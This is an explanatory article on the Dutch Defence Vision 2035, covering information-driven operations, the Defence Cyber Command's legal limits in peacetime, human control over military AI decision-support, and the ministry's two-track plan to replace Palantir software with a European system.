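# The Dutch Defence Vision 2035 and information-driven armed forces

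## What the 2020 Defence Vision said and what it would cost

Defence Vision 2035 (*Defensievisie 2035*) is a Dutch Ministry of Defence policy document describing the armed forces the Netherlands would need in 2035. Minister Ank Bijleveld-Schouten presented it to parliament on 15 October 2020, also on behalf of State Secretary Barbara Visser, according to Rijksoverheid's *Defensievisie 2035* (2020), the government's publication page. *Defence Vision 2035*, the ministry's one-paragraph English summary, gives the aim as a smart, technologically advanced organisation that adapts well and acts on the best information.

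A Dutch government normally sets out its defence decisions in a white paper (*Defensienota*), which turns political choices into measures and budgets. In its 2020 vision, *Vechten voor een veilige toekomst* ("Fighting for a secure future"), the Dutch Ministry of Defence instead offered later governments principles for organising the forces and an inventory of what the forces would need. The ministry said its cost figures were not a claim on the next budget round, and it meant to start on the principles whatever the budget.

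The 2018 white paper had already settled how to spend an extra €1.5 billion a year, as the minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020), her written answers to 76 questions from the lower house's defence committee. The ministry had also made information-driven operations (*informatiegestuurd optreden*) a priority in that white paper. In 2020 it went further and called them the basis of the future defence organisation.

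### Threats abroad, weaknesses at home

The Dutch Ministry of Defence started from eight kinds of threat. Cyberattacks and foreign influence came first, and in the foreword the minister recalled the Russian attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The list also included attacks on vital infrastructure (Schiphol airport, the port of Rotterdam, the internet cables under the North Sea), the modernisation of the Russian and Chinese armed forces, the spread of weapons, terrorism, extreme weather and poverty on the edges of Europe. Much of this is hybrid conflict, in which a state mixes military and civilian tools, often through proxies, and stops short of open war.

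The Defence Vision 2035 lists twelve problems on the Dutch and allied side. The ministry admitted that its forces were no match for potential opponents in exercises that play out threat scenarios. It saw a risk of "drowning in the seas of information", because it could not yet filter, analyse and use everything that came in. It often could not tell who was behind a hostile act, which made it hard to choose a lawful and proportionate response. The security services and ministries that would have to detect a hybrid campaign still worked too separately.

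Other problems had little to do with information. The ministry had cut 12,000 posts in 2012 and now struggled to fill those that remained. It did not expect recruitment to get easier, because the country had four working people for every older person in 2012 and would have two in 2040. Twenty years of missions against low-technology opponents had made expensive weapons for heavy combat a lower priority. Successive cuts had fallen on stocks, logistics, buildings and IT to spare combat units. The ministry did not say whether these shortages were more or less serious than the forces' lack of information.

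### Three properties and ten principles

The ministry's answer was a profile for 2035, with three general properties and ten "design principles" beneath them.

| Property | Design principles |
|---|---|
| Technologically advanced | 1. Unique people and less labour-intensive capabilities; 2. Flexible action: fast, scalable, self-reliant; 3. Strong capacity to innovate; 4. Escalation dominance, with partners |
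| Information-driven | 5. Authoritative information position; 6. Multidomain and integrated action |
| Reliable partner and protector | 7. Transparency and visibility in society; 8. A stronger, more self-reliant Europe; 9. More specialisation within NATO and the EU; 10. Strategic capabilities for a resilient society |

Under principle 5, the Dutch Ministry of Defence wanted forces that can describe their surroundings quickly, understand them and anticipate changes. Sensors in the field would send data to central points in the organisation, where staff would analyse and filter it and send each unit the part it needs. Artificial intelligence would speed up decisions. This would give the forces one shared picture of an operation, good enough to spot a threat early, establish who is behind it and avert it, if necessary by acting first.

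Principle 5 also covers the use of information as a weapon, for example in electronic warfare. The ministry wanted to be among the leaders in NATO and the EU in information-driven operations by 2035, with defensive and offensive tools for the information environment, meaning the people, data, networks and media through which information spreads and influences behaviour. It repeated that all this must stay within legal and ethical limits, but did not say where those limits lie. It also acknowledged that it depended too much on others for information and software, that its IT had a backlog, and that specialists were so scarce that it proposed training them with partners in return for some years of service.

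Principle 6 concerns how the parts of the armed forces work together. The Dutch services developed around land, sea and air, but the ministry now also counted space and cyberspace as military domains, and had set up the Defence Cyber Command for cyberspace. It wanted commanders to plan and lead across all five domains at once, together with allies and civilian bodies. One technical obstacle was that the forces owned too many systems that could not connect to each other, so the ministry proposed to make interoperability a deciding criterion when buying equipment.

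A second, deeper obstacle is that hybrid campaigns are permanent, have no fixed location and fall under several ministries, whereas a Dutch military deployment usually has an end date and a defined area. The ministry acknowledged this mismatch and proposed more joint analysis, strategies and exercises with its partners. These measures help with coordination but do not settle what soldiers may do when no deployment is in force.

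### What "information-driven" means

The fullest definition came three years later, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Informatiegestuurd Optreden*, a policy vision of 2023. It follows the three parts of the Dutch name:

1. Inform (*informatie*): collect and analyse the right information faster, so as to understand the situation better.
2. Decide (*gestuurd*, "steered"): use that understanding to take faster and better decisions.
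3. Act (*optreden*): achieve the desired effects with the available means, military or other.

The ministry then separated three uses of information. Information is an aim when the forces gather it to understand their surroundings and forecast what may happen. It is a means when commanders use it to decide and give orders, both in preparing and in deploying units. It is an "effector", the military word for whatever produces an effect on an opponent, when the forces use it instead of a shell or a bomb. Examples include malware that disables a radar and social media messages meant to change people's minds. The ministry distinguished between these two because malware alters a thing, while the messages influence perception and will.

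These uses build on one another. The Dutch Ministry of Defence expected commanders to keep choosing the weapons they know if only their information position improved. If command improves as well, they can make a well-founded choice between, say, an F-35 strike and a frigate's gun, but the effect remains mainly physical. It is only at the third level that they have an alternative to physical force, such as an effective cyber weapon, which can take months or years to develop for a particular target.

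Traditionally, a commander forms a plan, which determines what intelligence the staff must find. Under the new concept, the information already available helps to shape the plan. The ministry conceded that in practice the two approaches are converging. It also said that not everyone shares everything, because sharing depends on the task, the type of deployment and the legal basis, and that more data can overload the people who have to use it.

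In one of the five scenarios behind the 2020 vision, the Dutch Ministry of Defence imagined a state bordering a NATO ally stirring up unrest, possibly as a prelude to violating that ally's territory. The campaign also reaches the Netherlands, with cyberattacks on military and civilian targets and attempts to influence the public. A gas pipeline then explodes, and a local action group claims the attack, but there are signs that the foreign state is indirectly involved. The state's aim is to disrupt decision-making and put pressure on NATO.

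The ministry used the scenario to look for weaknesses and did not take it through the three steps, so the following is only an illustration:

- **Inform.** Analysts compare technical traces from the cyberattacks, data from the pipeline, what the police know about the action group, and the accounts that spread its claim online. They want to know whether the explosion is a separate crime or part of the campaign, and how sure they can be. Here information is the aim.
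- **Decide.** Ministers, police, intelligence services and commanders work from the same picture. They choose whether to guard other pipelines, whether to consult allies, and whether to name the foreign state in public. Information is now a means, and its quality matters more than its speed: if they blame the wrong party, they add to the confusion that the attacker wanted.
- **Act.** Soldiers protect other sites in support of the civil authorities, and specialists help to restore networks. The government might publish its evidence to undercut the false claim, or order a cyber operation against the systems behind the attacks. In those last two cases information is the effector.

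Nearly everything depends on the first step, which takes place largely inside the Netherlands, in peacetime, with data about Dutch residents. The concept describes what the forces would like to be able to do in such a case. It does not settle whether they have the mandate, meaning the legal authority to collect the data or carry out the operation.

### The price

The Dutch Ministry of Defence calculated that meeting every need as well as possible would cost an extra €13–17 billion a year. The largest item was international obligations, chiefly the capability targets agreed in NATO and the EU, at €6.5–8 billion. Agility and preparation for the future, which included combat support and innovation, would cost €3.5–5 billion. Modern business operations (buildings, IT, maintenance, staffing) and information-driven operations would cost €1.5–2 billion each.

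That puts information at about 12% of the total at both the low and the high end of the ranges. This looks modest for something the ministry called the basis of the whole organisation, but the real share was probably higher. The ministry cautioned that the four categories complement and partly depend on each other, and that items needed for information-driven work also appear under the other headings. For instance, the use of information as a weapon in all domains is listed under agility, and IT repairs under business operations. The real share can't be calculated from the published figures. In 2023 the ministry wrote that information-driven operations are in essence not a project with a business case or a budget, but a different way of thinking and working.

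The size of the first item reflects how far the country had fallen behind. NATO had assigned the Netherlands 152 quantitative targets (numbers of units and weapon systems) and 64 qualitative ones (such as how well trained units are). According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence, the country fully met 28.9% of the quantitative targets, partly met 62.2% and missed 8.9%. It fully met 48.8% of the qualitative targets. The shortfalls were mainly in striking power and the ability to keep fighting. Of the three priority targets, one concerned intelligence and reconnaissance, and the others were a full mechanised brigade and support for forces in an area of operations. The vision's annex therefore contains good evidence for the view that the Netherlands should first rebuild its mass.

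In 2020 the ministry expected to spend 1.48% of GDP on defence, a share that had risen only because the pandemic was shrinking the economy. NATO's norm was 2%, and its European members averaged an estimated 1.8%. The ministry sketched three growth paths. The table shows the extra money each would require per year, in billions of euros, on top of the budget at the time.

| Path | 2024 | 2030 | 2035 |
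|---|---|---|---|
| European NATO average in 2024, then 2% of GDP in 2030 | 3.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 2% of GDP in 2024 | 5.4 | 7 | 7 |
| All needs in the vision by 2035 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 16 |
| *Existing budget, for comparison* | *11.8* | *11.2* | *11.2* |

The third path would have brought the defence budget to about €27 billion in 2035, some 2.4 times the planned level. The other two paths end at an extra €7 billion, roughly the cost of the international obligations alone. On these numbers, a government could reach the NATO norm, put its promises to allies first, and have almost nothing left for the other three categories, including information. The categories overlap, which weakens that conclusion somewhat, but the ministry acknowledged that the full programme would cost more than the NATO norm.

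### First reactions

Bijleveld defended the vision at its presentation, saying it would guide all future decisions "even if there is no money involved", because otherwise "you are fighting yesterday's war". SWZ Maritime, a shipping magazine that carried the report by the news agency ANP, called the full €13–17 billion unrealistic and said the ministry's own people realised this. ANP reported that much of the vision's content had already been started or announced.

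Tim Sweijs, director of research at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, stressed that the document was not a white paper. He told Camargos Pereira (2020) of the trade publisher Shephard Media that any concrete results would depend on the government formed after the 2021 elections and on how far it took up the plans. The same article reported a personnel shortage of 20–25%, or around 10,000 unfilled positions. Sweijs thought the forces would need more highly educated people with different skills, but they were already failing to recruit enough of the people they had traditionally looked for.

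Members of parliament asked for specifics and got few. Several asked about the army's brigades and whether it had enough heavy infantry to face a strong opponent. The minister replied that the vision dealt with the "what", and that the "how", meaning the actual units and equipment, would come later. Asked in the Tweede Kamer's list of questions which capabilities she wanted to acquire for the authoritative information position, she said the vision named none because that depended on future budgets and belonged in a white paper. She also would not give a cost for preparing the forces for hybrid threats and the information environment. She argued that such threats affect every part of the organisation, so she could only point to the full €13–17 billion.

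The minister's reasoning on hybrid threats is defensible, but it left parliament unable to judge what a smaller sum would buy. She also declined to rank the ten principles, saying that they formed a single profile and reinforced each other. She was asked whether the passage on the 2% norm was "a bit gratuitous" without a budgetary path behind it, and whether the €16 billion a year should come from debt, higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. She pointed to the growth paths in the vision and left the choice to later governments.

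## The Defence Cyber Command and the legal limits on acting in peacetime

The Dutch Ministry of Defence set ambitious goals for cyberspace in its 2020 vision but wrote very little about the Defence Cyber Command, the unit that would have to meet them. Principle 6 mentions that the command had already been founded, but none of the ten principles gives it a size, a budget or a new task.

The ministry wanted to be among the leaders in cyberspace and in information-driven operations generally, and to be able to act first against a threat with information as well as conventional weapons. It listed cyber tools and intelligence among the things at which the Dutch forces already excelled, but wrote that opponents who used cyberspace and space innovatively were a step ahead.

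Dutch policy gives the armed forces three main tasks: defending Dutch and allied territory, upholding the international legal order, and supporting the civil authorities. The ministry extended the first task to include "digital territory" and conceded that a clear distinction between the three had become increasingly artificial. This matters legally because what soldiers may do with information depends partly on which task they are carrying out.

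### What the Command does and who decides

The Christian Democrat MP Van Lanschot said in a committee debate on 28 January 2026 that the Command had existed for about ten years and was set up to carry out offensive cyber operations (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2026). Under the Defence Cyber Strategy (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025), the Command runs military cyber operations. It also directs the use of all cyber capabilities on behalf of the Chief of Defence, the country's highest-ranking officer.

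The Defence Cyber Command does not own all of the armed forces' cyber capabilities. The army, for example, has a battalion for cyber and electromagnetic activities, which could switch off an opponent's systems or electricity to clear the way for an attack on land or from the air. Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, told the committee that he preferred to keep such units close to the troops they support.

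The Command also depends heavily on the Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD). To disrupt a network, an attacker must first learn how it is built and find a way in, which is intelligence work. The ministry calls the MIVD's role in cyber operations indispensable, and teams from the Command work both with the service and inside it.

Soldiers and intelligence officers may carry out similar cyber activities, but under different rules. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), Brekelmans's successor, explained the division of powers to the Senate in June 2026 in *Nadere vragen inzake kabinetsreactie op het AIV-advies 'Hybride dreigingen en maatschappelijke weerbaarheid'*. The following summary combines her answers with what Brekelmans told the committee in January.

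| | Intelligence route | Military route |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The MIVD, often with people from the Command | The Command |
| Typical action | Finding out who is behind an attack; taking the attacker's servers offline | A counterattack, as a last resort, to avert a hostile act or protect an essential state interest |
| Basis | Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 (Wiv) | A government decision for each case, within international law |
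| Control | An independent review committee (CTIVD); a closed committee of parliament | The usual parliamentary procedure for military action |

The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, a civilian official, normally leads the response when a cyberattack hits Dutch society. The intelligence services and the armed forces may become involved once the attack threatens national security, for instance by causing vital sectors to fail.

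Parliament's role in the military route is less settled than it appears in the table. Brekelmans first told the committee that a cyberattack with a large effect requires the same parliamentary decision-making as any other military activity. A moment later he said a mandate from the House was desirable "in some cases", depending on the context, but did not say which cases.

### Why wait, and why not

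The Ministerie van Defensie argues for acting earlier because cyberattacks never stop. In its 2025 strategy, the ministry admits that deterrence in cyberspace is too weak and that states and groups linked to them keep threatening vital processes despite the measures taken so far. If the armed forces may act only during a deployment, their opponent will already have had years to do reconnaissance.

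The command will also have few weapons to use if it has to wait for a crisis before preparing, because cyber weapons take so long to develop. A commander who gets permission on the first day of a crisis can send an aircraft, but can't use malware unless someone has already studied the target network and written the code. On this view, that preparation has to happen in peacetime. Erkens, an MP for the liberal VVD, told the committee that the law is still based on a division between peace and conflict that stopped applying in cyberspace long ago.

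Artificial intelligence may be making delay more dangerous. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told the Senate that models such as Mythos, which is good at finding weaknesses in software, are structurally changing the pace of both attack and defence. She added that defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so her point supports acting faster in general more than it supports offensive operations.

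Critics can accept all of this and still object, partly on privacy grounds, to soldiers collecting data or entering networks without a mandate. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's own 2023 policy vision on information-driven operations lists the conditions that European privacy law places on personal data. Among other things, an organisation must have a lawful basis, a specific purpose stated in advance, and no more data than it needs. Information-driven operations are hard to reconcile with the last two conditions, because a unit that wants to understand its surroundings and anticipate changes cannot know beforehand which data will matter.

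The intelligence services have their own law and overseer because secret collection is so intrusive. A second objection is that soldiers who do the same work outside that law also escape the overseer. In the Senate, the Party for the Animals argued that the lines between acts of war, domestic security and crime-fighting are fading, making it harder to say which body may respond. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius agreed that the threats are becoming more complex but replied that the law fixes each body's tasks and powers. Her answer is good in principle but weaker in practice, because the same people can work for both the Command and the intelligence service.

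Cyber operations in peacetime also risk escalation. Van Duijvenvoorde of the right-wing Forum for Democracy told the Tweede Kamer committee that permanent cyber activity outside a formal conflict is a political rather than a technical choice, and asked where the limit lies and who guards it. The ministry wrote in 2023 that Dutch offensive operations would probably have repercussions for vital services at home. Civilians would therefore bear part of the risk, which is a strong reason to involve parliament before an operation.

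The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. The need to prepare is most convincing for a hostile state's military networks, and the privacy objection is strongest for data about people in the Netherlands, so a rule that suits one case may be wrong for the other.

### The LIMC and the Brouwer commission

The dispute came to a head after the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), a Dutch army unit, gathered information inside the Netherlands. The Brouwer commission investigated the affair. The ministry sent parliament its response on 13 January 2023 and promised to share its policy vision on information-driven operations, which had until then been an internal document.

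It did so that July. The covering letter, Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023), quotes two recommendations by the commission on policy and law:

- Work on legislation that would allow the forces to process personal data for information-driven operations where necessary.
- Reconsider the three main tasks, and also the distinction between readying units and deploying them.

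Both sides can find support in the first recommendation. If the forces needed new legislation to process personal data in this way, the existing law was not sufficient, as the critics said. But the commission also thought that such work might be necessary, and that parliament should then provide a legal basis for it.

The second recommendation addresses the underlying problem. "Readying" covers everything units do to prepare, including training and exercises. Units preparing for conventional warfare can do this without affecting outsiders' rights, as when a tank crew practises on a heath. Analysts who practise on the real internet, however, handle real people's data even though they have not been deployed. The commission was also questioning the division into three tasks, which the ministry had called artificial in 2020.

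The ministry collected cases in which units ran into legal problems with information during their preparations, asked the Netherlands Defence Academy to study whether the strict distinctions still worked, and began talks with other security organisations about how they depend on one another. By July 2023 it had solved the first cases within existing law. The advice had asked for work on legislation, but the ministry read it cautiously and would consider new legislation only for problems it could not solve within existing law.

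In its policy vision, the Dutch Ministry of Defence went a little further, writing that it will have to explore whether the law needs revising if what the forces want to do can no longer be reconciled with what they may do. The ministry also called mandates to work with data a precondition for information-driven operations. So it accepted the critics' premise that permission comes first, but left open the possibility of seeking broader permission.

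The affair may have changed the concept itself very little. In May 2021 the ministry promised that a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of privacy risks, would accompany the vision. It had never done one for a policy vision. Its data protection officer received the assessment on 9 June 2023 and advised on 28 June that parts of it needed additions. The ministry left the vision unchanged and sent it to parliament six days later.

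Ministerie van Defensie also described two ways around the problem that required no new law. The first was to practise in a simulated information environment, and a four-year study would determine which exercises could take place there. The second was to let individual soldiers or parts of units work under the authority of the MIVD, and so under the intelligence act. This second option has since become important for the Cyber Command. It gives soldiers a legal basis and answers the complaint about missing oversight by putting their work under the review committee. However, it does not separate soldiers from spies, and it makes the Command's preparations depend on what the intelligence service may do and has time for.

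### The Defence Cyber Strategy of 2025

On 3 October 2025 the ministry replaced its 2018 cyber strategy, after an evaluation had found a need for a more strategic course, a concrete approach and clearer direction of the cyber units. In their covering letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025), Brekelmans and State Secretary Gijs Tuinman announced a "permanent proactive" effort to put more offensive counter-pressure on attackers, both in armed conflict and in the "grey zone" between peace and war. The forces would help recognise aggressive actors in time, disrupt their activities and make their tools unusable, in coordination with diplomacy, law enforcement and counter-intelligence. The Netherlands would still try to avoid escalation.

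The strategy comes much closer than the 2020 vision to answering the question of peacetime action. It gives the ministry three cyber tasks: protecting its own systems, carrying out military cyber operations, and helping to make the Kingdom and its allies more resilient. For the second task, the ministry wants to be able to use cyber operations instead of physical force as well as alongside it. Planners are to consider cyber means at every level of command, including when they select targets.

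This would mostly improve the conditions for the Command's existing work. It would get more realistic training, and a new Cyber Fusion Cell at the MIVD would collect, analyse and share threat information for the whole ministry. A network of military cyber liaisons would build ties with allies. The ministry also wants commanders to be able to direct cyber activity permanently, within one set of laws, mandates, plans and orders. That would partly remove the mismatch it described in 2020 between continuous threats and temporary deployments.

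The strategy had no budget of its own. The ministry wrote that it needed money beyond its planned investments and would look for it in the regular planning process. Brekelmans told the Tweede Kamer committee that he could carry out the strategy within existing budgets but could not give a figure for the growth he hoped for.

MPs from several parties asked him what "permanent proactive" meant in practice. He answered that the services and the forces would try to detect threats sooner, take up certain positions earlier where necessary to observe them, and train so that they could attack if ordered to. He said they would not carry out a cyberattack that could count as an offensive military act. Under this reading, most of the new activity is reconnaissance and preparation.

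Brekelmans added that the Command increasingly operates "under the flag" of the intelligence act, in joint teams with the MIVD. This arrangement largely resolves the ministry's complaint that the Command arrives without knowing the terrain. But it also makes the proactive part of the strategy hard to debate, because ministers account for intelligence work only to a closed parliamentary committee.

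### The defence readiness bill

When the strategy came out, the ministry said it would use the room existing law gives it and work on new laws where it ran into limits. This went further than the 2023 statement that the law might need revising. The ministry's example was the defence readiness bill (*Wet op de defensiegereedheid*, or Wodg), which it said follows up conclusions from *Tanden voor de Leeuw* ("Teeth for the Lion"), a report it had sent to parliament in December 2024.

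Two parts of the bill concern cyberspace. The first would give the ministry a firm legal basis for keeping its own systems secure by writing that task into law. The second covers open sources, meaning information anyone can find, for example on the internet. Brekelmans told the Tweede Kamer committee that the forces face considerable restrictions on using such information, and that the bill mainly aims to loosen these within a clear framework.

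The second part raises the same questions as the LIMC did. In its cyber strategy, the ministry also plans to equip ordinary military units to use the internet safely as a source of tactical intelligence. Public information may still be personal data, and a state that collects and combines it can learn things about people that no single post reveals. Whether the bill settles the dispute will therefore depend on its safeguards: for what purposes units may search, whether they may look at people in the Netherlands, how long they may keep what they find, and who checks them. Brekelmans promised a proper framework but gave the committee no details.

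The bill seems to do less for offensive operations. Van Lanschot said that legislation still prevents the Command from carrying out operations independently, and asked whether it would soon be able to prepare and conduct them on its own. Brekelmans did not answer directly. He said the bill was an important contribution but would not solve everything, and that existing powers were in principle sufficient to carry out the strategy. If so, the ministry's strongest argument, that soldiers need to prepare in peacetime, is no longer mainly an argument for changing the law, because intelligence powers already allow much of that preparation.

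On 28 January 2026 the bill was with the Council of State, which advises on legislation before it goes to parliament. Brekelmans said he would send it to the House once he had dealt with the advice. In the spring the Senate asked whether current law was adequate. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius replied in June that the matter had her constant attention and pointed to a separate reform of emergency law.

A revision of the intelligence act is also under way, covering supervision of the services and review of their operations. Brekelmans wants it to require organisations to share certain information with the services, because an attacker will look for the weakest spot, which may be a municipality unwilling to cooperate. The revision could matter as much as the readiness bill for peacetime data collection, since the Command does so much of its work under that act.

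### What the public can know about the Command

The ministry does not disclose how many of the Command's posts are filled. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told the Senate that staffing figures would reveal how ready the unit is, and that hostile states or criminals could exploit this. For the same reason, she would not compare Dutch capabilities with those of Russia, China or North Korea. She said the ministry can still attract enough talent despite a structural shortage of specialists, and she rejected compulsory service for them. A Defence Cyber Academy was still being set up.

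Secrecy about readiness is reasonable, but outsiders have to take the reassurance on trust. In the January debate, Van Lanschot said people in the field were telling him that departures remained as high as ever. Tuinman replied that he saw the opposite. He told the Tweede Kamer committee that the ministry's IT organisation had hired more than 400 people in a year and a half, and that 20 of the 36 people who had just completed a reservist course in Breda were cyber reservists. The ministry has moved these reservists from the general pool to the Command. These figures are encouraging, but the 400 work in IT as a whole, and the 20 reservists are weak evidence about the Command's permanent staff.

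Ministers say even less about operations. Tuinman gave only one example, and it was defensive. For the NATO summit in the Netherlands, the Command, the ministry's IT organisation and private security companies built a "cyber shield", which he said had kept the network closed fairly well. Neither minister described an offensive operation by the Command. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to check whether the goal of being among the leaders in NATO and the EU has been met. Brekelmans placed the Netherlands in the leading group of countries but admitted that this is hard to score.

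## Artificial intelligence, human decisions and dependence on suppliers

The 2020 vision mentions artificial intelligence (AI) under three of its ten principles. Under principle 5, the Dutch Ministry of Defence expected AI and data science to speed up and improve command decisions. Under principle 1, it wanted people and machines to work as a "team" so that a smaller workforce could do more. It thought this could work in command and control, logistics, crewed weapon systems, simulation and office work. Under principle 3, it made AI a research priority alongside quantum technology, robotics, 3D printing, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

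By 2035, at least 2% of defence spending was to go to research and technology, a share that European countries had agreed in the European Defence Agency. This target is separate from NATO's norm of 2% of GDP for defence spending. With the 2020 defence budget of €11.5 billion, the research and technology share would have been about €230 million a year.

The ministry said it would never leave some things to robots, including decisions over life and death. It also promised to keep the legal and ethical aspects of new technology in view, which is a weaker commitment. In an annex, it warned that faster and more precise weapons shorten reaction times and so put pressure on meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep real judgement over the use of force. It also expected some opponents to field weapons without such control. It did not say what Dutch forces should do when there is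 too little time for a person to judge.

### From research priority to strategy

The ministry first turned these passages into a research programme, the Strategic Knowledge and Innovation Agenda 2021–2025. The agenda emphasised short innovation cycles and putting results to use. Its AI topics included detection and deception in electronic warfare, counter-drone sensors, and faster collection and analysis of data for commanders.

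The Data Science and AI Strategy 2023–2027 covers the whole organisation, which the ministry wants to be "data-driven" by 2035. It has four aims: IT that shares data quickly and safely, uniform data management, staff with the right knowledge, and working methods that make use of the data. The ministry chose five areas of application:

- vehicles, vessels and aircraft that work without a crew
- intelligence, and support for commanders' decisions
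- supply, and forecasts of when equipment will need repair
- office and management work
- safety

A central chief information officer, who sits on the ministry's executive board, provides a shared platform and sets the rules for data access. Each service has its own information officer, and units develop applications themselves because they know the work. DataLab, which opened in the ministry's IT command in June 2021, helps them turn experiments into usable tools. A Data Science Centre of Excellence at the Netherlands Defence Academy does research and trains officers.

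The applications the ministry has made public are modest. DataLab has worked on using image recognition to find submarines in satellite pictures taken in several bands of light. The Deep Vision team of the Marechaussee, the military police, experiments with sensors, robotics and language models, which could, for example, help combat people smuggling. In the strategy's first years, most projects were still in research or development.

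Under this programme, the ministry was developing frameworks to document how each algorithm works, what choices its makers made and how units use it, along with a system for verifying and accrediting applications. The Marechaussee built AI in-house partly to stay independent of commercial suppliers, but the ministry later came to rely on an American company's software for decision support.

### How data become advice

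An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) combines and analyses data to help commanders decide, without taking the decision itself. In Ministerie van Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid*, an internal decision note of 23 June 2026, the ministry's chief information officer wrote that such a system turns real-time data streams into clear, well-founded advice and so makes decisions faster and more accurate. In a letter to parliament six days later, Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), State Secretary Derk Boswijk, Tuinman's successor, called these systems the backbone of every mission.

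Neither document explains how the data become advice. Systems of this kind generally work in roughly five steps, shown here with an invented example of vehicles moving towards a bridge:

1. The software collects drone video, radar tracks, intercepted radio traffic, patrol reports and figures on the forces' own stocks.
2. It matches records that seem to concern the same thing. Three separate reports become one column of twelve vehicles.
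3. Models classify the vehicles, estimate where they are going and attach a degree of confidence to both.
4. The software proposes and ranks options, such as watching the column, blocking the road or attacking, with the likely effects and costs of each.
5. The commander chooses an option, changes it or rejects them all. New data then show what happened, and the cycle starts again.

Early errors carry through to the end. If one of the three reports described a group of refugees, the commander may still see twelve military vehicles and a sensible list of ways to stop them. A person first gets involved at the fifth step, after the software has shaped both the picture of the situation and the options.

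### Does the person who approves still decide?

The best argument that humans still decide when they use AI starts from the fact that commanders have never worked from raw data. Staff officers filter reports and draw up plans, and a general who picks one of three staff plans is still regarded as having made the decision. If software filters the reports faster, the commander may have more time for judgement. Without it, the commander may also make worse decisions, because the staff cannot read everything that comes in. This fits the ministry's worry about having more information than it can handle.

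In the Tweede Kamer committee debate of 28 January 2026, Erkens called the focus on human control praiseworthy but warned against naivety. He said that Russia and Ukraine both use AI to steer loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike) in the last phase of flight, so that jamming no longer stops them. He expected target selection and battlefield decisions to become more automated too. He also cited a warning from the German company Helsing that swarms able to decide faster than any human might be only months away.

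The opposing argument is that people can meaningfully approve advice only if they can see what it rests on, have time to check it and are free to refuse it. A commander can question a staff officer and hold that officer responsible, but may not be able to get usable reasons from a complex model. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, particularly when they are busy and it has usually been right. The most serious problem is that the system's main benefit is speed, and checking its advice reduces that benefit, so commanders will be under constant pressure to check less.

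Van Lanschot took this side in the debate, saying that AI must never fully replace human judgement, least of all over life and death. He said there must be a "human in the loop", meaning a person who has to act before the system's proposal takes effect. But an AI-DSS always formally leaves the decision to a person, so it satisfies both this requirement and the rule from 2020 even if the commander approves its proposal after two seconds.

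Tuinman, then state secretary, pointed out that autonomy has several layers. A drone may fly by itself, coordinate with other drones or maintain its own communications without selecting targets. He also said that with systems that shoot down drones, there is no longer time to make sure the right target is selected. Yet he told the committee that there is always a human brain somewhere that thinks things through or takes the decisions. Both remarks can be true only if a person decides beforehand what the system may attack and where. That seems acceptable for an incoming drone, but it is much harder to defend for an attack on a building or a group of people, where the facts can change after someone has set the rules.

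So the answer probably differs by type of decision, and much of it can be tested. The ministry could give trained staff a mix of sound and deliberately wrong advice under realistic time pressure, and count how many errors they catch compared with staff who work without the system. Logs from exercises could show how long commanders take to decide and how often they reject the advice. Logs alone would not be enough, because a rejection rate near zero could mean either excellent advice or inattentive commanders. Reports of incidents and near misses would show whether the test results hold in practice.

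The ministry has not given parliament such evidence with its AI-DSS policy. Boswijk's letter and the note behind it announce a test phase for the future European system, but they include no test results, audits or incident reports for the software in use now. The letter does not discuss human control or humanitarian law. The note lists "none" under "legal considerations". That may refer only to sending the letter, but it is odd for a policy on software used to advise commanders. Van Lanschot had asked in January how the ministry monitors its use of AI and tests it against humanitarian law, and Brekelmans gave no direct answer.

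The ELSA Lab Defence, a network of universities and public defence partners, studies when military AI is ethically, legally and socially acceptable. It examines whether soldiers are better off with a complex model or a simpler one that may be less accurate but is easier to explain. It also studies how the public and defence staff see military AI. Because defence bodies take part, its research can't fully replace an independent audit.

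### Dutch diplomacy on military AI

The Netherlands has done more in public on international rules. In 2023 it and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Attending governments issued a call to action for using AI in line with international law and without undermining stability or accountability. South Korea hosted the second summit, and Spain was due to host the third in February 2026.

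The ministry reported to parliament on these efforts in a letter of 15 December 2025, which was on the agenda of the January debate. Van Lanschot noted the minister's statement in the letter that the Netherlands leads the international dialogue, and encouraged him to continue. Brekelmans told the Tweede Kamer committee that the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed a resolution, which the UN General Assembly had adopted by a very large majority.

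He explained that international humanitarian law applies to AI but that no specific rules exist, so countries have not agreed on what is acceptable. He expected opponents to break any agreement, but said it would still allow others to hold them to account and perhaps impose sanctions. He rejected both a very restrictive approach and complete freedom, and agreed with Erkens that the Netherlands should not bind itself so tightly that it falls behind. He said Dutch companies face no more specific legal restrictions than their opponents do.

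Van Lanschot asked whether the minister wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI. Brekelmans replied that binding rules would be very welcome but were not yet in sight, and that moving too fast would drive countries away. This is a reasonable way to build support, but Dutch commanders will not have an international standard any time soon for how much checking counts as control. The ministry would have to set that standard itself.

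### The two-track policy of 2026

Armed forces around the world use software from the American company Palantir as a data and AI backbone, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Critics object to the company's links with armies in current conflicts and with American immigration enforcement. On 2 June 2026 the D66 MP Jagtenberg asked Boswijk about a news report that Palantir could access secret Dutch defence data. Boswijk promised the House an explanation, which he provided in his letter of 29 June.

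The Dutch Ministry of Defence acknowledged that Palantir dominates the market for AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) and set out two tracks. The first and main one is a European system. When Boswijk wrote, the ministry was working out the technical building blocks and assessing how mature the European alternatives were. It was also discussing a joint development agenda with Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Norway, and approaching European technology companies. An integration team would later install, test and introduce the system. The ministry expected "the basis" to work by mid-2028, after which it could gradually phase out Palantir.

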